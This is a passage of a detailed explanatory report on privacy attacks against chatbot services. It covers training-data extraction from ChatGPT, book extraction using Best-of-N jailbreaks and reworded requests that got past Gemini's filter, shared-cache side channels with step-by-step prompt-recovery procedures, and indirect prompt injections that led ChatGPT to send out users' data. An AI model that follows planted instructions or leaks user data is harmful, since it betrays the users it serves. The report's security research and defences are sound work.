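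Only single-token words had this effect. The researchers measured it on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose token probabilities are visible. After about 250 repetitions of a single-token word, the chance of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions. Repeating "company" drew out training data 164 times as often as repeating "know".

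Nasr and colleagues could only guess at the cause. Developers join many documents into one long training sequence and put a reserved token between them, so a model learns to disregard everything before that token. OpenAI stops users from entering the token, but repeating a word many times may imitate it. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the lists of numbers that direct the model's attention became increasingly similar to those for the start-of-text marker as a word repeated. This fits the guess, but LLaMA 7B did not produce training data when it diverged, so the resemblance can't fully explain the cause.

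The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including excerpts from novels, complete poems, computer code and a bitcoin address. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. ChatGPT produced more than 93% of the passages only once, which suggests that further queries would have yielded mostly new ones. A Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of items seen only once to infer how many remain unseen, put the number of distinct 50-token sequences that could be recovered at 1.5 million or more. The researchers thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but that estimate assumes that ChatGPT would follow the same curve as a much smaller open model.

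The researchers also searched 15,000 replies for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and checked whether these appeared in the reference set. Memorised personal details appeared in 16.9% of the replies they tested, which would be about 2,500 replies. Elsewhere they describe the information as belonging to "dozens of individuals".

A follow-up test showed how well the chat training had hidden this memorized text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced and applied the standard method, giving it the beginning of each and asking for the next 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them correctly, while the instruct model completed 75%. A tester who used only this method on ChatGPT would have missed over 90% of the text it had recited.

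### A patched exploit and a remaining vulnerability

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. They thank OpenAI for working with them on a mitigation. CPO Magazine noted soon afterwards that the company had made no public statement. 404 Media's *Google researchers' attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data* reports that ChatGPT refused when the journalists tried to repeat the attack. According to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, the attack still worked on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so the fix may not have covered every way of accessing the model.

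The researchers expected any such fix to be limited. In *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, their account for general readers, they distinguish a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the system, from an exploit, which is one way of using it. A filter that blocks one particular database command stops some SQL injections but doesn't fix the underlying flaw. Similarly, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to refuse requests for endless repetition, or filter them out, but the model would still hold the memorised text and could still diverge.

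If this is right, an attack that doesn't use repetition should also be able to recover training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) described one that relies on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, which OpenAI offers as a service. The researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT to continue text instead of conversing, and it again produced training data, including pieces of New York Times articles. A fine-tuned copy isn't the chatbot that the public uses, but it starts from the same parameters. The result supports the distinction, since the patch for repetition didn't apply to this attack.

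Removing the vulnerability would require a model that memorises less. Deleting duplicates from the training data, an obvious way to reduce memorisation, achieved little for Pythia, a family of open models trained with and without deduplication. The estimated number of extractable sequences fell from about 4.4 million to 4.1 million for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, and barely changed for the one with 6.9 billion. Nasr and colleagues blame deduplication that was too coarse to catch many repeated passages.

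Newer models still memorise training text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can repair real software, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions almost word for word.

### Novels from four companies' chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract specific books, whereas the attack on ChatGPT did not control which text came out. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books that an open model was known to have memorised or that were likely candidates for memorisation.

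The researchers began by giving the model the opening words of a book and asking it to continue the text exactly. If it refused, they used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request, such as altering capitals or shuffling words, and submits up to 10,000 versions until one works. Once the model had continued the opening closely enough, they kept asking it for more without supplying any further text from the book.

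Scoring the result was difficult because a model may change a word or skip a line and then return to the original. The researchers' program first found every run of identical words that appeared in the same order in the book and the output. It joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded any shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything shorter than 100. Suppose the model reproduces 60 words, changes six, and reproduces another 55. The gap is too wide for the first round, but both runs are long enough to survive it. The second round joins them into a block that counts as 115 words, since the changed words earn nothing. The final score, near-verbatim recall, is

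nv-recall = m / |B|

where m is the number of matched words in the surviving blocks and |B| is the number of words in the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest block (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
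| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of George Orwell's *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, and no model could continue even its opening.

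The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and usually ran each test once, so the table should not be read as a ranking. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, but they also had to supply more of the book.

"None" in the table refers only to the jailbreak. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text at first cut Gemini off with empty replies. The researchers got past it by changing the model's settings and rewording their requests. They had to shorten Claude's replies for a similar reason. Grok 3 came closest to having no safeguard, although it eventually refused to continue *1984*.

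Ahmed and colleagues informed all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but the researchers do not say their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The four models date from 2025, and their scores may not hold for later ones.

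### How much of a book is 90%?

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from other books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. The researchers report that the output covered 85–90% of the words in some books.

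Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure. Cooper, who worked on both the ChatGPT and the four-company studies, points out that the measure counts any match of five consecutive words, when the usual minimum is about 37. It also pools matches from 100 attempts at every passage. The summaries include names, events and sometimes phrases from the original, so the model could produce short matches without having memorised anything. Cooper says the researchers should have run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, to measure how much coverage arises by chance.

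In the revised version of the study, Liu and colleagues also compare the test books with unrelated books and their outputs, and report much lower coverage for these comparisons. This helps to rule out common phrases as the explanation, but it does not test for words that the summary supplied. They also break the coverage down by length of match. In the tests across authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of more than 50 words, or about 2.7% of a typical book. Results varied widely between books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of that length, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain.

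The study's most useful evidence on hidden memorisation concerns Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta released it both before and after training it as an assistant. By the same five-word measure, coverage reached 92% in the original model, with matches of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was 10.5–24.5% after assistant training, then rose to 49.7–80.3% when the researchers fine-tuned the assistant on Murakami. The exact percentages have the weaknesses that Cooper describes, but the pattern fits the idea that assistant training suppresses memorised text without erasing it.

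### Who would do this

Asking the chatbot to repeat a word would have been of little use to somebody looking for one person's data. The attacker could slightly influence the kind of text that came out, since "book" and "poem" tended to produce literature, but could not ask for a particular person. When a reply appeared to contain personal details, they were real 85.8% of the time. But the researchers confirmed passages by finding them in public web data, where an attacker could have looked for them directly. Carlini adds that almost everything they recovered was dull boilerplate.

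The danger is greater for a model trained on private records. Carlini gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and releases it. An attacker might then obtain information that can't be found with a search engine, and one who already knew the start of a record could try to get the rest by prompting the model with it.

A copyright claimant is in a much better position. An author who suspects that a model has memorised their novel already has the text, so they can choose where to begin and check every word of the answer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that a model's average rate of memorisation matters little in copyright law, which concerns particular works. Price also matters less to a claimant, since the $120 spent extracting a slightly faulty copy of *Harry Potter* is a small sum for evidence in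 a lawsuit.

Copyright lawsuits have created demand for evidence that models can reproduce their training text. In two American cases decided in 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges noted that the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are now pending, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.

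On that test, the method of extraction could matter as much as the amount recovered. OpenAI's lawyers have already argued against the New York Times that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way", according to Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*. That objection has some force when the text came from sending Claude 258 scrambled requests, and more when somebody fine-tuned a model to extract it. It has less force for Grok 3, which continued *Harry Potter* when the researchers asked. Simple prompts were also enough to extract the text in a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI in Germany. The court ruled that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright, and OpenAI appealed.

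## Other users' prompts recovered through a shared cache

Besides the text its model memorised in training, a chatbot service holds stored computations on prompts that customers sent in the last few minutes or hours. Many services reuse these computations to save time and money. If they reuse them across customers, one customer may be able to find out what another has sent.

The attacker infers another user's prompt from a side channel, which may be a faster reply, a change in the order of replies, or a token count in the usage report that comes with an answer. The text of the model's answers does not reveal the prompt, and the attacker does not have to intercept the victim's encrypted traffic.

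### Why two prompts can share stored work

The list kᵢ that helps to determine how much attention a model gives to an earlier token i is called that token's key. Each earlier token also has a second list vᵢ, the value, which holds the information the model can take from it. The model adds up the values in proportion to the attention weights aᵢ:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

A token's key and value don't change as the conversation grows, so the server computes them once and stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Without it, the server would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

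A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce identical entries for that opening. *I Know What You Asked*, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, gives the example of one person who asks an imagined IT expert how to install Windows and another who asks the same question about Linux. The server can reuse the first person's entries up to the last word and compute only "Linux". The match has to start at the first token, though, so a prompt that begins "Translate this sentence" can reuse nothing from one that begins "Help me translate this sentence".

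Caching can make replies start much sooner. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a model with seven billion parameters on prompts that shared an opening of 2,119 tokens. The first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the opening and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was already in the cache. Providers pass on some of the savings to customers, and OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models. A business like the appliance shop benefits especially, since every request from its chatbot begins with the same system prompt.

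### What Bob can learn about Alice

Suppose Alice, a lawyer, uses an online service to summarise a long draft agreement between two companies. Bob has a copy of the draft and wants to know whether anyone is working on it. He uploads it to the same service, which puts the same instructions before it, so his prompt matches Alice's from the first token. If the service shares its cache between customers and Alice's entries are still there, Bob's reply starts sooner than it would for an unrelated document of the same length. He may not need to time the reply, because many providers report how many input tokens came from the cache.

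Bob learns that somebody recently sent this text, but not who. He also gets only one reliable test, because his own request puts the document in the cache. A second request would get a fast reply whether or not Alice ever used the service.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, designed a test that allows for such complications. They play both customers and use a newly generated random text, so that nobody else could have sent it. These are typical cached-token counts from their tests with OpenAI's models:

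| Request, in order | Count if the customers share a cache | Count if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends the text | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

Bob's first request shows whether he and Alice share a cache. Alice's repeated request confirms that caching was working. Without that check, a count of zero for Bob might just mean that nothing was being cached. Bob's unrelated text confirms that the service does not report a high count for every request.

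### PROMPTPEEK: reading a prompt from the order of replies

Bob already had the document, but an attacker who knows only the opening of a prompt can recover the rest by trying different continuations, keeping the one that matches, and repeating the process. Wu and colleagues built an attack called PROMPTPEEK that does this one token at a time.

The attack targeted SGLang, free software for running language models on a server. By default, SGLang first serves the waiting request with the longest match in the cache. The attacker is an ordinary user who knows this rule and how the model divides text into tokens, which companies usually publish. Suppose a victim's prompt begins "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has recovered the first three words, each of which is one token.

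1. The attacker asks a language model on their own computer for likely next tokens and gets "an", "a" and "the". They also choose a very unlikely token, such as "%", to make a dummy request.
2. They send enough copies of the dummy, "Imagine you are %", to occupy all the places in the batch that the server is processing. Later requests have to wait, and the dummy text enters the cache.
3. They send the three guesses, followed by another group of dummies. Every request asks for a reply of just one token, which keeps the load on the server small.
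4. The server sorts the queue. The dummies match four cached tokens. The guess "an" also matches four, thanks to the victim's prompt, while "a" and "the" match only three. The reply to "an" therefore arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the wrong guesses come last. If every guess is wrong, they all come last.
5. The attacker adds "an" to the recovered text and starts again.

The victim's prompt stays in the cache only until the processor's memory fills up. The attacker cannot see when that happens, but can check whether one of their own earlier wrong guesses is still cached. If the server has discarded that guess, the victim's older prompt has probably gone too, and the attacker moves on to another prompt.

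Wu and colleagues ran the attack against Meta's Llama2-13B model on a single Nvidia A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Simulated users each sent 40 requests every three hours. The average length of the recovered text held steady up to about 200 users, then dropped with more users because their requests filled the memory sooner.

The researchers measured the cost of the attack with only one simulated user. Counting partial recoveries as successes, they report average success rates of 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the surrounding template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. Complete recoveries were less common when the attacker had no background knowledge, particularly for fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace, which contained emojis, typing errors and odd layouts.

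| Type of prompt | Attacker knows the template? | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Failed | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank (180) | No | 56 | 102 | 22 | 212 |
| Fill-in-the-blank (180) | Yes | 170 | 4 | 6 | 132 |
| Role-playing (153) | No | 120 | 33 | 0 | 126 |
| Role-playing (153) | Yes | 151 | 2 | 0 | 68 |
| Single instruction (1,000) | No | 899 | 101 | 0 | 172 |
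| Single instruction (1,000) | Yes | 997 | 3 | 0 | 50 |

Knowing the template helps the attacker, who could realistically learn it because everyone who uses the same application may send the same one. In one example, the template asked for an exercise and nutrition plan and left blanks for the user's sex, age, weight and height. The attacker needed 60 requests to learn that the user was a 35-year-old man who weighed 90 kilograms and was 5 feet 9 inches tall.

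That figure counts only the guesses. Each round also needs one group of dummy requests before the guesses and another after them, and each group must be larger than the server's maximum batch size, which was 16 here. Each guess in this test had its own round, so 60 guesses would have needed at least 2,000 dummy requests. A provider watching for unusual traffic would see both the guesses and the dummies.

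More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten attempts to guess, but a few took thousands, which raised the averages. In a question about the division of the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another prompt, the attacker made 1,200 guesses without finding the first token of a Turkish sentence. Attackers are likely to want names and other private details most, but these tend to be harder to predict than the words around them and so take more guesses.

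Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud service. A large provider spreads requests over many processors, so an attacker's guess may never reach the one that holds the victim's entries. The researchers also acknowledge that an ordinary user would struggle to single out a victim, since the cache does not show who sent each prompt. This would be easier if the attacker knew that a colleague used a particular template, or if the prompt contained a name or account number. The experiments also favoured the attacker because the model making the guesses was the same as the one under attack.

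### Timing a single token

PROMPTPEEK depends on SGLang's rule for ordering requests. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, measured the time to the first token instead, which can work whatever order the server uses. They estimated how much time one cached token saves on an A100 running a model with seven billion parameters:

time without the cache ≈ 2P / F = (14 × 10⁹) / (312 × 10¹²) s ≈ 0.045 ms

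time with the cache ≈ M / B = (0.52 × 10⁶) / (1.5 × 10¹²) s ≈ 0.00035 ms

P is the number of parameters, each used in about two arithmetic operations per token, and F is the number of operations the processor can do per second. M is the size in bytes of one token's cache entry, and B is the number of bytes the processor can load from memory per second. The cache makes this step more than a hundred times faster but saves less than a twentieth of a millisecond, which ordinary variation in network delays can easily hide.

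Song and colleagues therefore worked on a local network and used a larger model, which gave a clearer signal. A single measurement detected 88% of cached tokens and wrongly reported a match for 10% of uncached ones. With ten measurements per guess, they detected 99% and cut false matches to 0.3%. They had to clear the cache between measurements, which they did by sending unrelated requests until the server discarded the old entries.

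In a full attack on 200 secret system prompts, the researchers report 89% accuracy and an average of 111 queries per recovered token. But they mostly got only the opening of each prompt. Even among the 100 prompts that yielded the most text, they recovered an average of under 12 tokens, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens. The main obstacle was the program that proposed the next token, which had at most 80 attempts at each position.

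The timing signal also depends on conditions an attacker does not control. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap between cached and uncached replies was wider for larger models and longer shared openings. It was narrower on faster processors, and it almost disappeared when the server was busy, because requests then spent most of their time waiting in the queue.

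### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 to see whether they shared caches between accounts. The null hypothesis was that a prompt from one account had no effect on response times for another.

The prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, so no other customer could have sent them. To get a time without caching, the researchers sent a new string. To get one with possible caching, they sent a string from a "victim" account, then sent another from an "attacker" account with the same first 95% and a different ending. They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

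D = max over t of [ F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) ]

F_hit(t) is the share of replies to possibly cached prompts that had started by time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for new prompts. If the provider does not cache prompts, the two curves should be nearly the same. The researchers reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured, D, would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Even the most expensive tests of chat models cost less than $9 each.

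Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared cached prompts between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, but not the chat models tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

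The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's usage reports showed that it was reusing the researchers' prompts, but its response times did not reveal this. Some of the nine providers where the audit found no cache may therefore have one.

Gu and colleagues notified the affected companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting how their caches worked. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

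### Why the audit did not recover anyone's prompt

The audit showed that an attacker could test whether a given text was in the cache. Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts token by token, but failed in practice. Their method worked well when thousands of tokens matched, but its accuracy fell to chance as the match got shorter. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and repeating the measurement helped little because the first attempt had already put their own guess in the cache.

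Small errors also add up quickly because the chances for individual tokens multiply, as they do for memorised passages. If errors are independent, an attacker with 95% accuracy per token has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of recovering 50 tokens in a row. Recovering all 50 nine times out of ten would require about 99.8% accuracy per token.

That accuracy is hard to achieve because the attacker may have to reject many wrong tokens before finding the right one. At the 0.3% false-match rate that Song and colleagues achieved on their local network, 100 wrong guesses at one position would produce at least one false match 26% of the time. After a false match, no continuation fits the victim's prompt. An attacker who notices this can go back, but the abandoned guesses are now in the cache and may look like matches.

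### How relays undo the separation

By late 2025, direct customers of the large providers were better protected. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between separate accounts at any of them. Fahey then repeated the tests through OpenRouter, which relays requests to providers. OpenRouter's customers have their own accounts, but it normally forwards their requests under its own credentials. To the provider, the requests all appear to come from one organisation, so they are allowed to share a cache.

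Sharing between accounts reappeared for all three providers. Groq's usage reports showed cache hits in every test in which one OpenRouter account followed another. Fireworks did not report cached tokens in these tests, but its response times showed a clear difference. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of such requests had a match, but the prompts were random, so separate caches would have produced fewer. The sharing stopped when the two accounts used their own provider credentials, which OpenRouter allows. Fahey tested only one model from each provider and did not try to extract text. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation.

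Sun and colleagues call this loss of identity "key pooling". They examined five free programs for running relays and found that, by default, none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider. Three could choose a different credential for every request, so adding credentials would spread one customer's prompts over more caches. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's cached text through any of the five programs, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

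The researchers looked at OpenRouter again, using the 28 closed chat models that were among its most popular in the week to 1 August 2026.

| Result | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Cross-account reads on at least one route | 12 |
| No cross-account read on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

In a cross-account read, the provider reuses computations from one account's prompt for a second account, which receives a token count but not the text. The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the token traffic to the 28. The share of that traffic that was exposed may differ, because OpenRouter can send requests for the same model along different routes, and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

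A large relay can't easily give each customer a separate cache by getting more credentials. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and customers have to ask the company for an additional organisation. On its own service, Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with one Anthropic organisation and more than 100 customers must put some of them in the same workspace.

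### Eight words on a live route

Some routes report the exact number of cached tokens, which avoids much of the difficulty of relying on timing. Sun and colleagues used this count to recover a short secret through a commercial relay. They controlled both the attacker's and the victim's accounts, and had made up the secret, a sequence of eight words, for the test.

The attacker knew the long text that came before the secret and had a list of four possible words for each position. Each word was a single token. The attacker's own guesses would also enter the cache, so the researchers set up a comparison text of the same length with different random words at the start. The victim never sent it. They sent each guess twice after the comparison text, to store it and then read its count, and once after the victim's text. They then subtracted the comparison count from the victim's count. These were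 the results for the first word:

| Guess | Count after the victim's text | Count after the comparison text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| genius | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 |
| bone | 1,127 | 1,141 | −14 |
| picnic | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 |
| kitchen | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 |

The correct guess, "Bone", matched one more token than the others. The method got all eight words in a row, which random guessing would do once in 4⁸ = 65,536 attempts. When the researchers repeated the procedure without the victim's prompt, all the guesses tied, so the extra token must have come from that prompt.

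The attack took 128 requests, and the victim's prompts and the repeat brought the total to 258. For n positions with α possible words at each, the attack needs n(3α + 4) requests, with three for each guess and four checks for each position. With a list of 2,048 words, eight positions would take 49,184 requests. The cache entry would have to last throughout, and every request would have to take the same route. An attacker willing to accept more errors could skip some of the checks.

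Other attempts went less well. In two live runs with eight possible words per position, the right word stood out at all seven positions the researchers tested. But in each run, one wrong guess came back without the expected cache match, and the method stopped because it could no longer compare the guesses fairly. Of the 11 versions of xAI's Grok model that the relay offered, only one consistently reported counts to the exact token, while two others reported them in blocks of 128. The researchers say they found no stable commercial setting in which they could extract arbitrary text. Their success shows that the method can work on a live service, but under much easier conditions than an attacker would usually face.

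### Confirming a known text or reading an unknown one

Published success rates for cache attacks can be misleading because they measure tasks of very different difficulty. Addagada illustrates this with vLLM, a widely used server program that by default stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker gets no signal until a whole block matches. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows 152,000¹⁶ possible blocks, or about 10⁸³, although an attacker could use a language model to rule out most of them as unlikely. In a bank's template that asks for the transactions of one account, the only unknown part might be an eight-digit number, which leaves 10⁸ possibilities. An attacker who only wants to check whether somebody has asked about a particular account needs a single request.

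Song and colleagues tested this simpler task on a commercial service. They built an application that summarised documents with DeepSeek's model and sent every user's requests through the same developer account, as such applications commonly do. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and tried to tell which ones a victim had uploaded. The attacker counted any reply that started within two seconds as a match, and was right 89% of the time, with false matches for 5% of the documents the victim had not sent. These documents were much longer than the prompts in the 2024 audit, which may be why timing worked here on DeepSeek.

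A match reveals no new text, but it can still be valuable. A law firm's opponents might learn that the firm is working on a merger, or an investor's rivals might learn which company the investor is studying. A match could also confirm that a leaked system prompt is real, which researchers have otherwise had to check by comparing several extractions. The leaked wording would have to be exact from the first token, and the match would show only that some customer who shared the cache had used the prompt. If only a few customers share the cache, that may be enough to identify which one.

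Cached entries usually last for minutes, so the attacker has to probe the cache soon after the other user sends a prompt. Many providers also cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens. This protects a short message on its own, but not one that follows long public instructions. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published sets of instructions for the programming assistants Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than that minimum.

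Some applications use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them for questions with a similar meaning, so an attacker does not need the exact wording of a user's question. In a local test, Song and colleagues tried to detect whether a user had asked about a named person with a particular illness. They detected 81.4% of such requests with one query and 95.4% with five. The five queries also gave a false match for 15.2% of requests about the same person with a different illness, so a positive result would be weak evidence about anyone's diagnosis.

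### What isolation costs

The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues recommend this and expect it to keep most of the benefit of caching, since different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. That may be true of people who type their own questions, but programming assistants and other agents send thousands of tokens of standard instructions with every request. Sun and colleagues modeled costs using such instructions and real chat logs, and found that input cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much with completely separate caches as with unrestricted sharing.

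Users can have separate caches without separate machines. A server such as vLLM identifies each block of cached text by a hash, a short code computed from the block and the hash of the block before it. To create a separate namespace for each customer, the server adds a customer-specific value σ, called a salt, to the first block:

h₀ = H(σ ‖ block₀), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ blockⱼ)

H is the hash function. Alice and Bob have different salts, so the same document gets different codes and Bob's request cannot match Alice's entries. The server has to derive the salt from the authenticated account and a secret key, because an attacker who could choose the salt could copy the victim's. vLLM added an optional salt after this weakness was publicly registered as a security vulnerability in 2025, but it still shares its cache between users by default. With a salt at the start of the prompt, customers lose as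 much sharing as they would with separate caches.

A cheaper design adds the salt only where the private text begins. Customers still share the public instructions, which reveal nothing about them, but everything after that is separate. In the same cost model, this split raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Addagada estimates that the split would keep 93% of the time saved by caching if 2,000 of a prompt's 2,119 tokens were public, and 63% if 1,500 were. Both results are calculations, not measurements of a working service. The operator also has to put the boundary in the right place, because the cache will share a customer's name or a retrieved document if somebody marks it as public.

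Pennas and colleagues propose CacheSolidarity, a system that works without identifying which text is private. It lets users share an opening until a second user reuses it, then stops other users from matching anything beyond that point. It achieved up to 70% more cache reuse than separate user caches and up to 30% shorter delays. The restriction interrupts a token-by-token search, which needs many matches in succession, but it does not protect an entry against the first user who guesses it correctly. In simulated attacks on four collections of prompts, the attacker's first guess recovered private information from about 3% of prompts on average. An attacker who already has the whole document needs only that first request, so the system offers little protection against someone in Bob's position.

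| Defence | What customers still share | Main weakness | Estimated cost or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Nothing | Loses the savings on common instructions | 2.29–3.14 times the cost of full sharing |
| Salt from the first token | Nothing | Every server and relay on the route must apply it | About the same as separate caches |
| Salt after the public opening | Approved public text | Someone must mark the boundary correctly | 1.7–2.5% more than full sharing |
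| CacheSolidarity | Text that it has not yet isolated | The first correct guess still works | Up to 70% more reuse than separate caches |

Other measures make the signal harder to read. A provider can delay cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones, which still saves computing but doesn't make replies faster for users. The delay doesn't help if the usage report still shows the cached tokens. Rounding that count down gives an attacker less information. In a simulation with 192 secret words, an exact count let the attacker identify all of them, while rounding to multiples of eight left 16 or 17. But a request that matches thousands of tokens would still stand out, so rounding does little to stop an attacker from confirming a known document.

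Relays cannot yet fully use the best of these defences, because none of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured offered API customers a namespace that it promised to enforce. OpenAI has a field that influences which server handles a request, and when a relay filled it with a secret value for each customer, cross-customer matches fell from three out of three to none. But OpenAI documents the field as a way to improve caching and could change how it works. Customers who need reliable separation can use their own provider credentials or buy from the provider directly, but they lose some of the convenience and lower prices that led them to a relay. Even then, people within the same organisation may share a cache.

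## ChatGPT made to send out its users' chats and mail

ChatGPT has sent users' data to attackers after reading text that contained the attackers' instructions. This is much easier for an attacker than probing a shared cache, which requires inferring what other people wrote. Between September 2025 and November 2026, two security companies, Radware and Check Point, disclosed five such attacks, each of which got the data out in a different way. OpenAI has fixed the flaws behind all five.

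### What the attacks have in common

All five attacks need an assistant that can read private data, reads text an attacker wrote, and can send data out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The appliance shop's chatbot meets the first two conditions whenever a customer's order details and a stranger's product review are in the same prompt. An instruction in the review might make the chatbot answer badly, but the answer goes only to the customer. If the shop also let the chatbot open web pages, the reviewer could receive the order details.

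An assistant can leak private data just by opening a web page, because the website's owner can log the full address of each request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker who gets an assistant to add private data to an address can read that data in the log. The page can be blank. An image in a reply can leak data in the same way, since the chat window may load it without a click.

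Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described such thefts in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in material a model reads. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page made Bing Chat coax a user into giving their name and then offer a link with the name in it. The theft still depended on the user clicking the link. The researchers also warned that planted instructions could spread from one system to the next like a computer worm.

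In *Imprompter* (2024), Fu, Li and colleagues used a program to write the instruction by searching for an effective string of tokens, much as PLeak did. They then tried the string on commercial products. The string looks like gibberish, so a user who pastes it into a chat can't tell what it does. On Le Chat, the assistant of the French company Mistral, it made the model pick out personal details from the conversation and put them in the address of an image. The researchers report a success rate of nearly 80%.

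ChatGPT has more users than Le Chat and connects to more of their accounts. The table lists the five attacks on ChatGPT in the order they became public.

| Attack | What the victim had to do | How the data left | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Ask ChatGPT to research their mail | Added to a web address | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Ask for any task involving mail, or share a file | Spelled out by a choice of web addresses | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 |
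| Outbound channel | Paste a prompt, or use an attacker's custom chatbot | Domain-name lookups | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| Cross-account channel | Send a message in a chat that held the attacker's instruction | Tags in a shared software store | Before the report appeared | 8 September 2026 |
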